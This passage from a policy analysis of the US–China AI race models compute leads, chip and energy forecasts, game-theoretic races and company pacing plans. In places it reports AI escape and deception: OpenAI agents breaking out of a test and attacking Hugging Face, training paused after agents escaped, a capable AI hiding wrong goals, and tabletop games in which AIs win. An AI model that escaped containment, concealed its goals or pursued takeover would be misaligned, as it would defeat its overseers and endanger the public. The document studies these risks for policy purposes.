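Patel expects Chinese factories to add 5 to 10 gigawatts of domestic chips in 2028, out of roughly 70 gigawatts worldwide. If Chinese chips then provide two-fifths as much computing power per watt as foreign chips, as he suggested for 2029, they would account for 3 to 6 percent of the world's new computing power. Epoch forecasts that Chinese production will equal about 1 percent of Nvidia's output alone. The two forecasts probably differ mainly over how soon CXMT can make good memory in volume. In Rhodium's strong-production case for 2030, China has a fifth as much compute as the United States, much of it from domestic chips. If Epoch is right about 2028, Chinese production would have to grow extraordinarily fast between 2028 and 2030 to reach that level.

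After 2028 Epoch expects the main problem to shift from memory to the performance of each chip. Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. To get around the limits of its lithography, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia should have stacked chips two years earlier, made on a much finer process. Epoch's, Rhodium's and Patel's projections all end in 2030, so the lithography forecasts are almost the only evidence for 2031 to 2034.

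### Energy

China has far more electricity available for AI than its chips can use. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China could power the equivalent of 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the projected American capacity. China has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal power a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time.

Huawei's best system at the time needed 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. If that remains true, the 280 gigawatts would do the work of

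280 / 2.5 ≈ 110

gigawatts, which Goujon and colleagues still consider enough to match American compute in 2030. Patel's forecast of 30 gigawatts or less in 2028 would use only a small part of China's supply, so power will not hold China back unless it first makes many more chips.

The United States could run short of electricity rather than chips. Long waits for grid connections, slow permits and a backlog of equipment orders limit how much power the country can add before 2030, and Patel mentioned efforts in New York, Texas and Ohio to restrict data centres or make them more expensive. A power shortage in the early 2030s would slow the growth of American computing power while Chinese chip production was rising, which would narrow the gap. Goujon and colleagues think new nuclear and geothermal plants could ease the shortage during the 2030s, but these technologies have not yet reached commercial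 scale.

### Converting compute into months

A compute ratio doesn't measure the US lead in months. The rough conversion below is the author's own. It uses effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, because better methods let a developer train the same model with fewer chips.

Suppose the leader's effective compute multiplies by *g* every year and the follower has 1/*R* as much at any time. The follower has today what the leader had *L* years ago, where *g* multiplied by itself over *L* years equals *R*. So

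g^L = R, and therefore L = ln(R) / ln(g).

With a ratio of 5 and 24-fold yearly growth, the lead is ln(5) / ln(24) = 1.61 / 3.18 ≈ 0.51 years, or about six months.

The 24-fold rate is the product of two estimates. Patel said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew three- to fourfold during 2026, and Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The calculation uses the upper end of Patel's range. However, Patel measured compute in watts, and newer chips do more computing per watt, so the true rate may be higher.

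Companies can't add compute at this pace for long. Patel expects the world to have a little over 200 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and to add 90 to 100 in 2029, an increase of less than 50%. In the interview, he and his host estimated that adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost $5 trillion at current prices, or $7 trillion to $10 trillion including the buildings and power plants needed for later growth. The slower case in the table therefore assumes sixfold growth. Compute doubles every year, counting better chips, and methods improve threefold, though the threefold figure is a guess.

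| Compute ratio | Where Rhodium Group projects it | Lead at 24-fold growth | Lead at sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030, transactional policy, strong Chinese production | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 2030, transactional policy with weak production, or strict policy with strong production | 6 months | 11 months |
| 12 | 2027, strict policy | 9 months | 17 months |
| 17 | 2030, strict policy, weak Chinese production | 11 months | 19 months |

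The formula roughly agrees with some other estimates of the gap, though this may be luck. At the fast rate, Rhodium's ratio of 6 without strict enforcement gives a lead of nearly seven months, close to the current lag of about six months on tests that developers could not easily prepare for. A ratio of 12 gives nine months, which is also the furthest that Ahmed reported Chinese models might fall behind. But the ratio of 25 to 50 between Anthropic and a typical leading Chinese company gives 12 to 15 months, about twice the measured lag or more.

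One possible explanation, according to Patel, is that total compute matters less now than it seems to. Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts over about two months for the first stage of training Mythos, although it had far more available. About half of a leading company's compute goes to research, 40 percent to serving customers and only 10 percent to developing models. A Chinese company with 200 megawatts could therefore attempt a training run of similar size, though it would have little compute left for anything else. Patel expects more compute to go into training as AI automates research, which would make the ratio of compute between US and Chinese companies matter more.

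#### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is that the two countries may not have the same methods. It assumes that Chinese companies learn about each improvement as soon as American ones do. The AI Futures Project thinks this is nearly true, because methods leak so quickly between companies. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute will produce a lead in methods, especially once AI models do much of the research, because discovering better methods takes many experiments. Anthropic wants stricter controls, which its argument supports, but the reasoning is sound as long as the leader can keep its discoveries secret.

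The formula can allow for this. If Chinese companies learn new methods *d* years late and methods improve *a*-fold a year, the lead becomes

L = (ln(R) + d × ln(a)) / ln(g).

With a ratio of 5, a six-month delay and the fast rates above, the lead grows from six months to between nine and ten months. Distillation tends to shorten the lead, because a Chinese company can use it to gain some of the ability that an American company used compute to develop.

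This also gives a way to test Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months. When both sides have the same methods, a one-year lead needs a compute ratio equal to one year's growth, which is 24 at the fast rate. Anthropic's ratio of 11 gives a lead of only nine months. To be 12 months behind, Chinese companies would also have to learn new methods about five months late, which is plausible if American companies guard their research well. To be 24 months behind, they would have to learn them more than two years late, which is hard to believe unless the leading companies stop selling access to their best models.

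The formula also assumes steady growth and leaves out how each country divides its compute among companies and uses. China could shorten its lag without any new chips by pooling the ones it has, as it does in the *AI 2027* scenario, or by stealing a finished model.

### Why slower progress lengthens a lead

The lead is calculated by dividing by the growth rate, so the same compute ratio gives a longer lead when progress is slower. A ratio of 5 gives a lead of six months at the fast rate and 11 months at the slow rate. Suppose the United States enforces its controls strictly and has a ratio of 12 in 2027, when progress is fast. By 2030, Chinese factories have done well, the ratio has dropped to 5, and progress has slowed to sixfold a year. The US lead would grow from nine months to 11, even though the US compute advantage fell by more than half.

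A later AGI date does not clearly favour China. If AGI is late because progress is slow, Chinese chipmakers get more time, but each month of catching up is also harder to gain. Patel expects China to "catch up drastically" in semiconductors if progress is slow, which could happen while the lag in months barely changes. To cut the lag to six months at sixfold annual growth, China would have to reduce the ratio of American to Chinese computing power to about 2.4, lower than in any of Rhodium's scenarios for 2030. In 2025 the AI Futures Project was more pessimistic, writing that poorly enforced controls would let the American lead shrink to near zero in 2030.

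The extra months are useful for work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as a three-month safety test or a negotiation between governments. They don't make the American models better relative to the Chinese ones, because a ratio of 5 is the same gap in effective compute at any speed of progress.

A plan that relies on those months is risky because progress may not stay slow. If AI began to automate its own development and effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, a ratio of 5 would give a lead of only about four months, and even a ratio of 17 would give little more than seven. These figures assume that Chinese companies would keep learning the new methods immediately. If American companies could keep those methods secret, the gap in effective compute would widen and the lead could grow. A government planning for AGI in the early 2030s therefore needs to know whether progress will be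 slow or fast in the last year or two before it, and it cannot learn that from chip forecasts.

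## Mathematical models and policy games of a two-country race

A country that is months ahead can spend that time on safety or on extending its lead, and the better choice depends on what the follower would do in the meantime. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, and since 2013 researchers have used it to build small models of competitors racing to develop a powerful and dangerous AI. Other researchers run policy games, in which people act out the race in the roles of governments and companies. Neither method can forecast what Washington and Beijing will do, but the models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions. Different models reach different conclusions about whether a smaller American lead would be more dangerous.

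### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

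Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

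The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. This matches the formula in the paper. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it as a special case of a more general model.

| Enmity | Gap | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
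| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

Shrinking the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the chance of disaster, but then cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.1 removes it. Because the formula divides the gap by the enmity, a country that loses half its lead can be just as careful as before if enmity also halves. If AGI arrives several years later, Chinese chip production would tend to shrink the gap, while enmity could rise or fall.

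The gap can be roughly converted into months. A gap of 1 equals the head start that a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose that full precautions would delay AGI by a year and that enmity is 0.8. A six-month lead is then a gap of 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.63. If slower progress stretched the lead to 11 months, as it would for a fivefold compute advantage at sixfold yearly growth, the leader would choose full safety. But if safety research also slowed and full precautions took 22 months, the safety level would stay at 0.63. A slower race is safer in this model only if the safety work takes a fixed amount of time.

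### Luck, secrecy and the loser's precautions

The formula has an implausible consequence. Two equally capable teams take no precautions at all, however friendly they are, because the team with the slightest edge is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score)),

where *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. For two equally capable states, their equations give a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), or 1 if that is smaller. With enmity at 0.5, both states take full precautions if *m* is 4 or less, but choose a safety level of only 0.4 if *m* is 10. Even at *m* = 4, a state that dropped every precaution would beat a fully careful equal 98 percent of the time. It doesn't do so because it would win an AI that was certain to fail. Parity is therefore much less dangerous than the original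 model implies, unless the race is extremely decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments will see a race as more decisive when they expect fast progress or know what has to be done. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States and Britain could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready, and the United States then spent heavily and took less care. If AGI arrives late because nobody knows how to build it, the years of uncertainty should be relatively safe. The danger would rise once the remaining steps became clear, which could happen in the last year or two before AGI, whenever it arrives.

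Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

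Two teams are safest when neither knows its own or its rival's capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it. If each team already knows its own capability, sharing that information reduces the danger when enmity is low, because many teams discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. Sharing can increase the danger when enmity is high. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is safer unless the race is very decisive.

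They illustrate this with four historical cases. In the late 1950s American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, because Nikita Khrushchev had exaggerated its production, and they rushed to build their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union four. After the launch of Sputnik, by contrast, the Americans knew they were only slightly behind, and raced. The other two cases are South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme and the states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One case for each combination of gap and secrecy illustrates the theory but is not enough to test it. The missile case resembles the US–China race, in which estimates of the gap made in the same year differ by many months.

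In the original model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. That is reasonable if the winner can stop everyone else, but much less so if the other country reaches AGI weeks later. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, and found that both states then take fewer precautions. Being careful lowers a state's chance of winning as much as before, but the other side's carelessness can now cause a disaster anyway. If enmity is 1, neither state knows its capability, and both states' precautions count equally, each state chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted. A US lead of a few weeks in the early 2030s would be much closer to this version than to the original.

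### When a narrower gap is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A narrowing gap is then dangerous, as in the original model. But when enmity is high, a larger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same work. Presumably a state that dreads being dominated, and that would lose if it were careful, has little reason not to take the risk.

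*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the follower is a source of danger, because competitors in the experiment developed less safely when they fell behind. If Chinese developers behaved the same way, a wide American lead would make them less careful, and the benefit of American caution would depend on them never catching up.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two governments that each choose to race to superintelligence or pause. They assumed racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. A ratio of 3 means the government thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the winner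 takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give the following outcomes.

| Leader's chance of winning an even contest | Both race | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

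Where the outcome depends on trust, each government would pause if it expected the other to, and race if it didn't. At parity, a joint pause can hold if both governments put the cost above 1.6, but if the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, the follower must put it above 3.6. The follower's threshold is higher because it could overtake a leader that pauses. Once the cost is high enough, though, a pause is more certain with a wide gap than at parity. Roussel and colleagues describe mutual racing as dominant near parity, but in their formulas it is most persistent at a modest lead, when the leader has about a 79 percent chance of winning, and less so at exact parity.

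The paper argues for a moratorium, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call for one. It also makes generous assumptions about a pause. When both governments pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, the front-runner is still more likely to win, and the risk falls from 15 percent to zero. A real pause might end with the safety problem unsolved or with a different country in front. Either possibility would make governments less willing to pause than the table implies.

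### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

People who want the United States to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs behind that view before rejecting it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Only the order of the numbers below matters, except in the calculation that follows. The trust dilemma's payoffs follow Katzke and Futerman's argument rather than their table, which reverses the two unequal payoffs.

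| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is holding back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back if

10p ≥ p + 1, or p ≥ 1/9.

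An 11 percent chance that the rival is complying would be enough to justify stopping, so inspections could be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the government would need a 50 percent chance. In the prisoner's dilemma even certainty would not be enough, because racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 4 and stopping too is worth only 3. The disagreement is therefore about whether a country would be better off racing alone and winning than if nobody raced.

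Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence, starting from the racers' own assumption that it would defeat any army. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing a war, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely any of this is, and their conclusion depends on governments accepting these claims. In one of their examples, a rational government would still build superintelligence because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control but a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise.

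In their account, a narrower gap makes war less likely but loss of control more likely. An American project far in the lead might provoke a Chinese attack, unless China failed to notice it. If China thought it could win the race, it would have less reason to attack, but both countries would then be putting nearly everything into speed and would have no margin for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a close race makes war unlikely. AI can't be counted like missiles, and cyberattacks may go unnoticed, so two governments could each go to war believing that they would win, a mistake that is easier to make when the real gap is small.

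Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list what they consider the three best arguments for racing. The first is that aligned AGI would bring huge benefits, and it is better to have them sooner. The second is that safety researchers may need more capable models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would also slow their work. The third is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into domination. They reply that a lead may not result in domination, and that if the US races, China becomes more likely to race too. They accept that racing might be justified against a rival certain to race.

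A later date weakens part of this case. A race is urgent only if AGI is feasible soon, and Katzke and Futerman say that if progress is gradual, other countries can keep up and no one gains a decisive advantage. If AGI arrives in 2033 after slow, steady progress, racing would gain the United States little, but the dangers that lead them to favor restraint would also shrink. If it arrives in 2033 through a sudden leap, their argument still applies in full, and China would probably be closer behind.

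Delay may also carry risks. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI. If the ambiguity is the main danger, a longer wait for AGI would prolong it. In one of the essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These measures would be useful whenever AGI arrives.

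In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave open which type of game the race is. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Both are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation is more stable. The basic model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI, which fits a long lead much better than a lag of a few weeks.

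### Models in which time passes

In most of these models, each side chooses once, at the same time, and the race ends. A later AGI date can be represented only by changing the gap, the level of enmity or the risk. Neither side can wait to see what the other does, respond to cheating, or use an extra year to learn. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that the teams in their model go straight to the equilibrium, and thought that in a longer race each side would cut its precautions gradually in response to the other. Roussel and colleagues list the single move as a limitation and expect that a pause would be rational only until extra safety was worth less than getting ahead.

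Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, while a company racing at full speed raises its capability at a rate of 1. When the more capable company passes the threshold, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. For a constant disaster risk λ, the companies

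- can only race if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β);
- can either race or pace themselves if λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α;
- have no racing equilibrium if λ is above (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2 and β = 1 in their examples. With a risk of 0.3, the companies race if safety progresses at half the speed of capabilities. At four-fifths of that speed, either outcome is possible. At nine-tenths, pacing is stable and an all-out race isn't. The same risk can therefore produce a race or a slowdown depending on how fast safety improves, which matters more here than in a one-shot model.

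More years don't automatically make the companies safer. If both race, capability pulls further ahead of safety every year, by 1 − *g*. Once the gap is large enough, the leader will race forever even where pacing is possible. A delay helps if capabilities slow while safety work continues, so that the companies start close enough to the threshold to stop. A leader that paces also loses its lead, because it waits while the follower catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that keeps racing gets only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. The companies in the model care only about profits, and a loss that small might not deter a government that also cared about the people a disaster would kill.

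Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that hides a new model before releasing it can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. Such delays already exist. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview about six weeks before its limited launch. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly concludes that when the danger is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals do, and that poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up.

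Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they assume that safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do. If safety researchers need frontier models to work on, as supporters of racing say, then pausing would also slow safety progress and be less useful. At RAND, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also moved beyond a single race for a prize by adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, which could create conditions for cooperation. A longer wait for AGI would give these risks more time to accumulate, so it could give the two governments a reason to cooperate even if relations between them did not improve.

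### Policy games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players represent states, including the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games in four years. Katzke and Futerman note that countries that fall behind in these games regularly go to war with the leader. The players often have not agreed on what a country with radically powerful AI is allowed to do to others, so those without it feel entitled to strike first. This fits the models in which a hostile follower is dangerous when it is far behind. A narrower gap in the 2030s might remove that motive, but it could also leave both sides thinking that a strike would decide the race.

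The AI Futures Project held roughly 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027* and still offers to run its exercise for others. In one player's account of two sessions, the outcome depended heavily on which country wanted to stop. In the first, a competent American president who was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, while the American companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

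China failed because it had little to offer. The United States had far more compute, and even Brazil would not back the Chinese proposal for fear of opposing Washington. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal from the start. A version of the game set in 2033 could give China its own advanced chips and several years to bargain, and either change might alter the result. There was only one session of each kind, and the person playing the AI drew its goals from a range that included aligned and misaligned ones, so the different endings might also have been luck.

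In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, participants act as the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. Two *Infinite Potential* reports cover six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and four runs of Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Such games can show what American officials would want to know in a crisis and which options they lack, but not how a race between two governments would develop, because the participants advise only one of them.

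A one-day game also compresses the years that matter most if AGI arrives later. Players can decide to build a chip factory or train safety researchers, but the facilitators decide how long that takes and whether it works, and the result of a game covering many years depends heavily on those rulings. Designers could test this by running the same scenario several times with AGI due in 2028 and several times with it due in 2033, changing only China's chip supply besides the date.

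## How companies plan to use a lead, and what they have done

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI also want American companies to be careful, and they think a lead would give those companies time to do so. Their plan has five steps: the United States gets well ahead, someone recognises that the next models could be dangerous, American developers slow down, they spend the extra time on safety, and they finish that work while they are still ahead.

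In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own AI safe, which would leave a margin of 18 months. If the two countries were level, he thought both would keep pushing forward because AI has so much economic and military value. Speeding up to gain a lead leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei relied mainly on export controls to hold China back, though he admitted that the plan might not work.

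### How long a lead lasts

The whole US lead today is about six months, on tests that developers could not easily prepare for. But that is the gap while both countries keep advancing, and if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they distill American models and copy American methods. *How to pace the US frontier*, written by the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, estimates that the lead in capabilities is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The one-year figure matters most for this strategy, and it is a judgement that nobody can test unless the United States stops.

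The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants to lengthen the lead. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute now gives the United States a lead of about eight months. American and allied factories make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, but gaps in the export controls reduce this to a tenfold advantage in usable compute. The White House has asserted, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand. IFP thinks that closing these gaps and tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage well above a hundredfold, adding several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add seven more, by an industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

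The sum is roughly right if the hundredfold advantage is achievable. At 24-fold yearly growth in effective compute, going from a ratio of 10 to 100 adds

ln(10) / ln(24) ≈ 0.72 years, or about nine months,

and 8 + 9 + 7 makes 24. But the highest ratio in Rhodium Group's scenarios is 17 in 2030. That would give a lead of about 11 months, or 18 with the gain from stopping distillation.

Amodei's example spends a quarter of the lead. The table applies the same fraction to the other estimates.

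| Estimate | Lead | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example, 2025 | 24 months | 6 months |
| Tests that are hard to prepare for, 2026 | about 6 months | 6 weeks |
| IFP, 2026 | about 8 months | 2 months |
| AI Futures Project, if American companies stopped | about 12 months | 3 months |
| IFP's best case after new policies | over 24 months | over 6 months |

### Recognising the dangerous point

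A company that slows down too early wastes part of its lead, but if it waits too long, it may already be using AI it can't control. The AI Futures Project would start slowing aggressively at about Automated Coder, its milestone for the full automation of coding. One risk of waiting for that milestone is that AI may pass more dangerous ones before people agree that it has reached this one.

Informed people already disagree about how close that point is. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests show a faster trend starting with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup as of August. IFP therefore wants the government to set thresholds in advance, so that companies move resources away from risky automated research only when they cross one. A threshold set in advance is harder to dispute, but someone must still measure whether a company has crossed it, and only the company's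 staff can use the most relevant models.

### What the time could buy

Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies use it to work on alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to show the problems that matter. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

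Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a few months would be far too little time. A capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late, so researchers can't rely on testing for failures and fixing them. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design, and those delays add up. Some safety measures would also slow the work permanently. He expects the total delay to be more than a year, and doubts that human researchers alone would manage it in ten. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed.

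In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for reducing the risk and labelled them A to D, from the most time for safety work to the least. *AI 2040*, which he helped to write, uses the same letters, and Zvi Mowshowitz lists the short names it uses for the plans in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The AI Futures Project estimated the times in the table for plans A and C.

| Plan | What happens | Time gained for safety |
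|---|---|---|
| A: Coordinated Slowdown | The US and China make a deal and check each other's compliance | years, perhaps decades |
| B: Fight China | The US sabotages rival projects | as long as the sabotage works |
| C: Burn the Lead | The US slows down alone | at most a year or so |
| D: Race to ASI (superintelligence) | Nobody slows down | almost none |

Plan C, the strategy that relies on a lead, can make AI safer but can't complete alignment if Kokotajlo is right about how long that takes. *AI 2040* favors Plan A but gives something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, so Plan C still matters as a fallback. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and that careful American regulation could cut this to about 40 percent without losing the lead. These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts,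 but they show that the AI Futures Project thinks even a successful use of the lead could be very dangerous.

### Amodei's pacing proposals

Early in 2026 Amodei considered a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on, but in September he called for one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

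He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

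Amodei's plan to pace AI development, which means taking enough time to make each model safe without halting training, still depends on a lead. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, and that Beijing's commerce ministry condemned the request.

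In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from doing all the work of building its successors, and would slow the advance of the most capable models. He still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

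The AI Futures Project has worked out how such limits might operate. Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies use all their chips to serve customers. In a milder version, they would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. According to Dylan Patel's breakdown, leading companies now spend about 60 percent on research and developing models, so the 5 percent limit would be a twelvefold cut. Companies would also have to publish nearly all their safety research. A company that disguised other research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors, so auditors would not need to judge whether research was really about safety.

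A third proposal would allow companies to use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The team's preferred system in the long run is a limit on risk, estimated by outside assessors, such as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per company per month. Over the 18 months the team supposes the most dangerous period would last at full speed, three companies at that limit would produce a total risk of

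1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

A slowdown lengthens that period, so the monthly limit would have to fall. If the companies took 30 months, the limit would have to be just under 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent.

### What the companies have done

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). In September, Anthropic made a unilateral promise to admit evaluators. This promise is easier to keep, since it places little burden on the company until the evaluators object to something.

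Anthropic has kept that promise so far. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it gave six people from METR employee-like access in October and can't veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), though it can ask them to delay publication. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. He says rivals adopt such practices when they lose job candidates who cite Anthropic's practice as the reason. However, OpenAI may have been responding to the White House, which had urged the industry to take similar steps.

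OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited two months at most. OpenAI also paused training after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months.

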